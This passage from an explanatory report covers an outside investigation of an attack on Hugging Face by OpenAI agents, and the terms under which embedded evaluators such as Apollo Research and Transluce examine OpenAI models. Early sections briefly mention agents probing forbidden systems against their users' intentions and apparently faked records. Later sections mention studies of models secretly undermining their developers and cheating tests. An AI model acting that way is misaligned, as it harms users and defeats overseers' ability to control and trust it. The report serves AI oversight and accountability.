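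Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about future access. They write in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate later incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers cannot see how the earlier drafts differed. A short public list of the changes OpenAI requested would help readers judge the company's influence.

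The investigators nevertheless think their work sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, answered their questions and shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. It also gave them more data after they showed the first set was incomplete.

The investigators' findings contradict OpenAI on the agents' motive and apparently on the faked records, so they do not read like a company's version of events. The critics have a stronger case about the limits on what the investigators could ask. For example, the seven questions did not cover why staff let the tests continue after the June alert. If this investigation sets a precedent, other companies can cite it when they ask for the same right to redact.

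### What a full investigation would need

METR had described a more thorough investigation in July, before this one began. It had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep track of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The August investigation met only some of the conditions:

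| What METR says investigators need | What they had in August |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | No access |
| Ideally, to retrain a model without parts of its data and see what changes | No such experiments |
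| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI |

With access to the training data, outsiders could check OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded the main model for probing forbidden systems, and judge whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that the public should not have to wait months for basic facts, and suggests that a narrower investigation could provide those first.

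## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer for weeks or months and can study models before customers use them. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, arrived after it had happened and spent six days at OpenAI. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies said they wanted embedded evaluators. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, but it gives them less access than its chief executive promised, and the public will see only part of what they find.

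### The September promises

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every internal use of AI. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument. But the attack supports the argument, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

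Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It welcomes calls for embedded evaluators from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and sets five conditions:

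- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. A frontier developer should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company would have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
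- Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a conclusion.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff who assess risks, including private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data would be an exception.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and says that METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have begun to use it. Some signatories, including the head of Transluce, lead or work for organisations that companies might invite in as evaluators. They would benefit from better access, but they risked losing invitations by asking for so much.

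OpenAI published its own list four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is standard for security flaws, but it is harder to justify when evaluators find that a company's safety tests are weak, because customers may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

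### The talks over who controls publication

The companies were promising independence in public while asking for significant control in private. According to Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have moved away from this position in its talks with some evaluators.

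Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new evaluators until those evaluators are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers about any large cuts.

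A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to redact it, because a company that withholds approval can prevent publication. A redacted report still appears, and readers may be able to see where something is missing. Anthropic's rule for new evaluators is therefore hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, although a review could catch a newcomer's honest mistakes.

The companies worry most that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. An embedded evaluator might learn how a company trains its models and then work at a rival a few months later. The people Reuters spoke to said the talks had covered letting company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocol also provides for "cool off periods", according to the headings of its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

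These precautions would reduce leaks, but they have drawbacks. An employee may be less willing to describe a problem to an evaluator if someone else from the company is listening. An evaluator that can work at only one company at a time has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement. It also cannot easily compare developers' practices, which is one of the most useful things an outsider could do.

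Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the training details that OpenAI removed from the August report might be useful both to a competitor and to anyone trying to prevent another attack.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work, and Transluce has published its own:

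| Evaluator | What it will study | What it will have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, released and unreleased, with versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards success | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
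| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to score well by cheating | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | The models' internal activity |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run and may find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving their models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

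Apollo Research and Transluce have explained their terms in the most detail. The comparison below uses Apollo Research's statements, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six people | People whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
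| Public reports | Two | One |
| What OpenAI can ask to remove | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something its employees had said | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

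Six people working five days a week for 17 weeks would work about 510 days, compared with 18 days on site for the three investigators in August. That is enough time to discover that the first records are incomplete, ask for more and start again, as those investigators had to. But OpenAI still decides whether to provide the extra records.

Transluce is taking no payment. OpenAI will cover its computing costs and supply devices and office space, much as it gave METR free use of its models in August. This meets the Forum's condition on payment, but Transluce must find money for salaries elsewhere.

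OpenAI can reject Transluce's staff for reasons of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable, though a company could use them to keep out an awkward critic. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or straight to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

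The tightest restriction concerns internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one but cannot publish any results about it. If the August investigators had worked under that rule, they could have published almost nothing about the attack. The rule may not apply to every evaluator, since Apollo Research says its second report will cover OpenAI's internal use of models.

Apollo Research has a different restriction. It cannot publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. But an employee's account is most valuable when no document records the problem, and in that case the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

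### How this compares with an employee's access

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

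Apollo Research's evaluators can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would therefore have to find another way to do it. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also said that the industry has no standards for this kind of evaluation yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if all of these statements are true, OpenAI may not have met Altman's promise.

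There are good reasons not to give outsiders everything an employee can see. Slack messages may contain customers' data, personal matters and plans unrelated to safety. But the Forum's letter already allows an exception for customers' data, and OpenAI could let evaluators search the channels used by its safety teams. Those messages could help explain, for example, why staff did not act on a warning.

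OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord of 29 September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but sees the company's silence about Altman's earlier, stronger pledge as a sign of retreat. Mowshowitz is still glad that OpenAI invited credible evaluators without being forced to.

### The dispute with Apollo Research

A disagreement over Apollo Research's access became public within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, adds that Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued.

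Apollo Research had planned to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one part of one model's training might help to test the first claim, but they would provide little information about how OpenAI's staff use other models. Nightingale likewise concluded that the access was not enough to test the claims.

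The wording of OpenAI's announcement is consistent with both accounts. OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and materials for the first stage of the work, without saying how many or who would select them. Chen's word "initial" suggests more could follow. But the announcement referred to models in the plural, so access to one part of one model's training is less than a reader would have expected.

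EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but Apollo still accepted them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, the public might have heard about the dispute only when the reports came out, or not at all.

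Using the right may still harm an evaluator. OpenAI chooses its evaluators, and Chen's reply shows that the company was unhappy with Meinke's statement. If OpenAI does not give Apollo Research a second assignment, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was punishing Apollo or preferred another evaluator. For this reason, the Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, but a promise not to sue an evaluator does not oblige a company to invite it back.

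### Who qualifies as an evaluator

Anthropic chose its evaluator differently. In September it named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stan links to a report that Anthropic is paying Faculty and said in the same announcement that this is not how evaluation should work. Payment does not by itself break the Forum's rules, which forbid only payment that depends on the findings. But the rules also exclude evaluators that do other significant business with a developer, so Faculty's independence depends partly on Accenture's dealings with Anthropic.

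Google has allowed a narrower trial, in which AVERI tested Gemini without working inside the company. Hassabis, Musk and Nadella support embedded evaluators, but their support commits their companies to much less than a signed agreement with published terms would.

A company that wants experienced evaluators has few to choose from, because they need technical skill, good security and some independence from the industry. Apollo Research and METR had both worked with OpenAI before. Evaluators who already know a company's systems save time, but the company can also favour those it has found easy to deal with. Commercial ties can also grow quickly. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing is some evidence of independence, but another evaluator might be tempted to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

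Evaluators also face political objections. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about dangerous AI. People who share beliefs may look for the same dangers and overlook others. The Forum's proposal to embed several organisations with different expertise would help, provided they do not all come from the same circle.

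Reuters reports that some experts fear that, without agreed standards or laws, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but until then companies can set most of the terms themselves. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, partly arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. Faisal says the company has offered evaluators such as Apollo Research as an alternative. The strength of OpenAI's argument depends on how much access those evaluators get.

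### What reaches the public

Outside evaluators have published information that the public could not have learned from using a company's products. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to develop new models. NPR reports that METR found a significant increase in speed, which worried people who fear that AI will soon build more powerful AI with little human involvement, and prompted calls for new regulation.

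Access does not guarantee a useful result, though, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Huo (2026) adds in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are many questions about the state of the science. An evaluator may have excellent access but no reliable way to detect the problem it is looking for.

A simple calculation shows how much a reassuring report should change a reader's mind. Let p be the reader's estimate, before the report, of the chance that a company's models have a serious hidden problem. Let q be the chance that the evaluators would find such a problem and be able to tell the public. If evaluators never raise false alarms, the chance that a problem exists despite a reassuring report is

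p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The table assumes the reader starts at 20% and uses invented values of q to show how the terms of an evaluation could affect the result.

| Terms of the evaluation | q | Chance of a problem after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access and freedom to publish | 80% | 5% |
| Narrow access or heavy redaction | 25% | 16% |
| The problem is in a model the evaluators cannot write about | 0% | 20% |

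In the last case, the report should not reassure readers at all, however thorough the evaluators were. Readers of Transluce's public report will therefore learn something about OpenAI's released models and how well the tests work on them, but little about the models OpenAI keeps for itself.

Readers cannot observe q, but they can estimate it if they know what an evaluator asked for and what the company refused. Transluce's promise to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers is therefore nearly as important as its findings. Without those records, readers could hardly tell an evaluator that searched fully and found no problem from one that the company had kept away from the evidence.

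The public can also benefit from findings it never sees. Goodfire may help OpenAI fix a fault during training, and the board committee that receives Transluce's unredacted findings could ask executives to change a policy. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on a company's decisions. The committee could publish how many recommendations it received and how many OpenAI adopted, which would make its influence easier to judge without revealing trade secrets.
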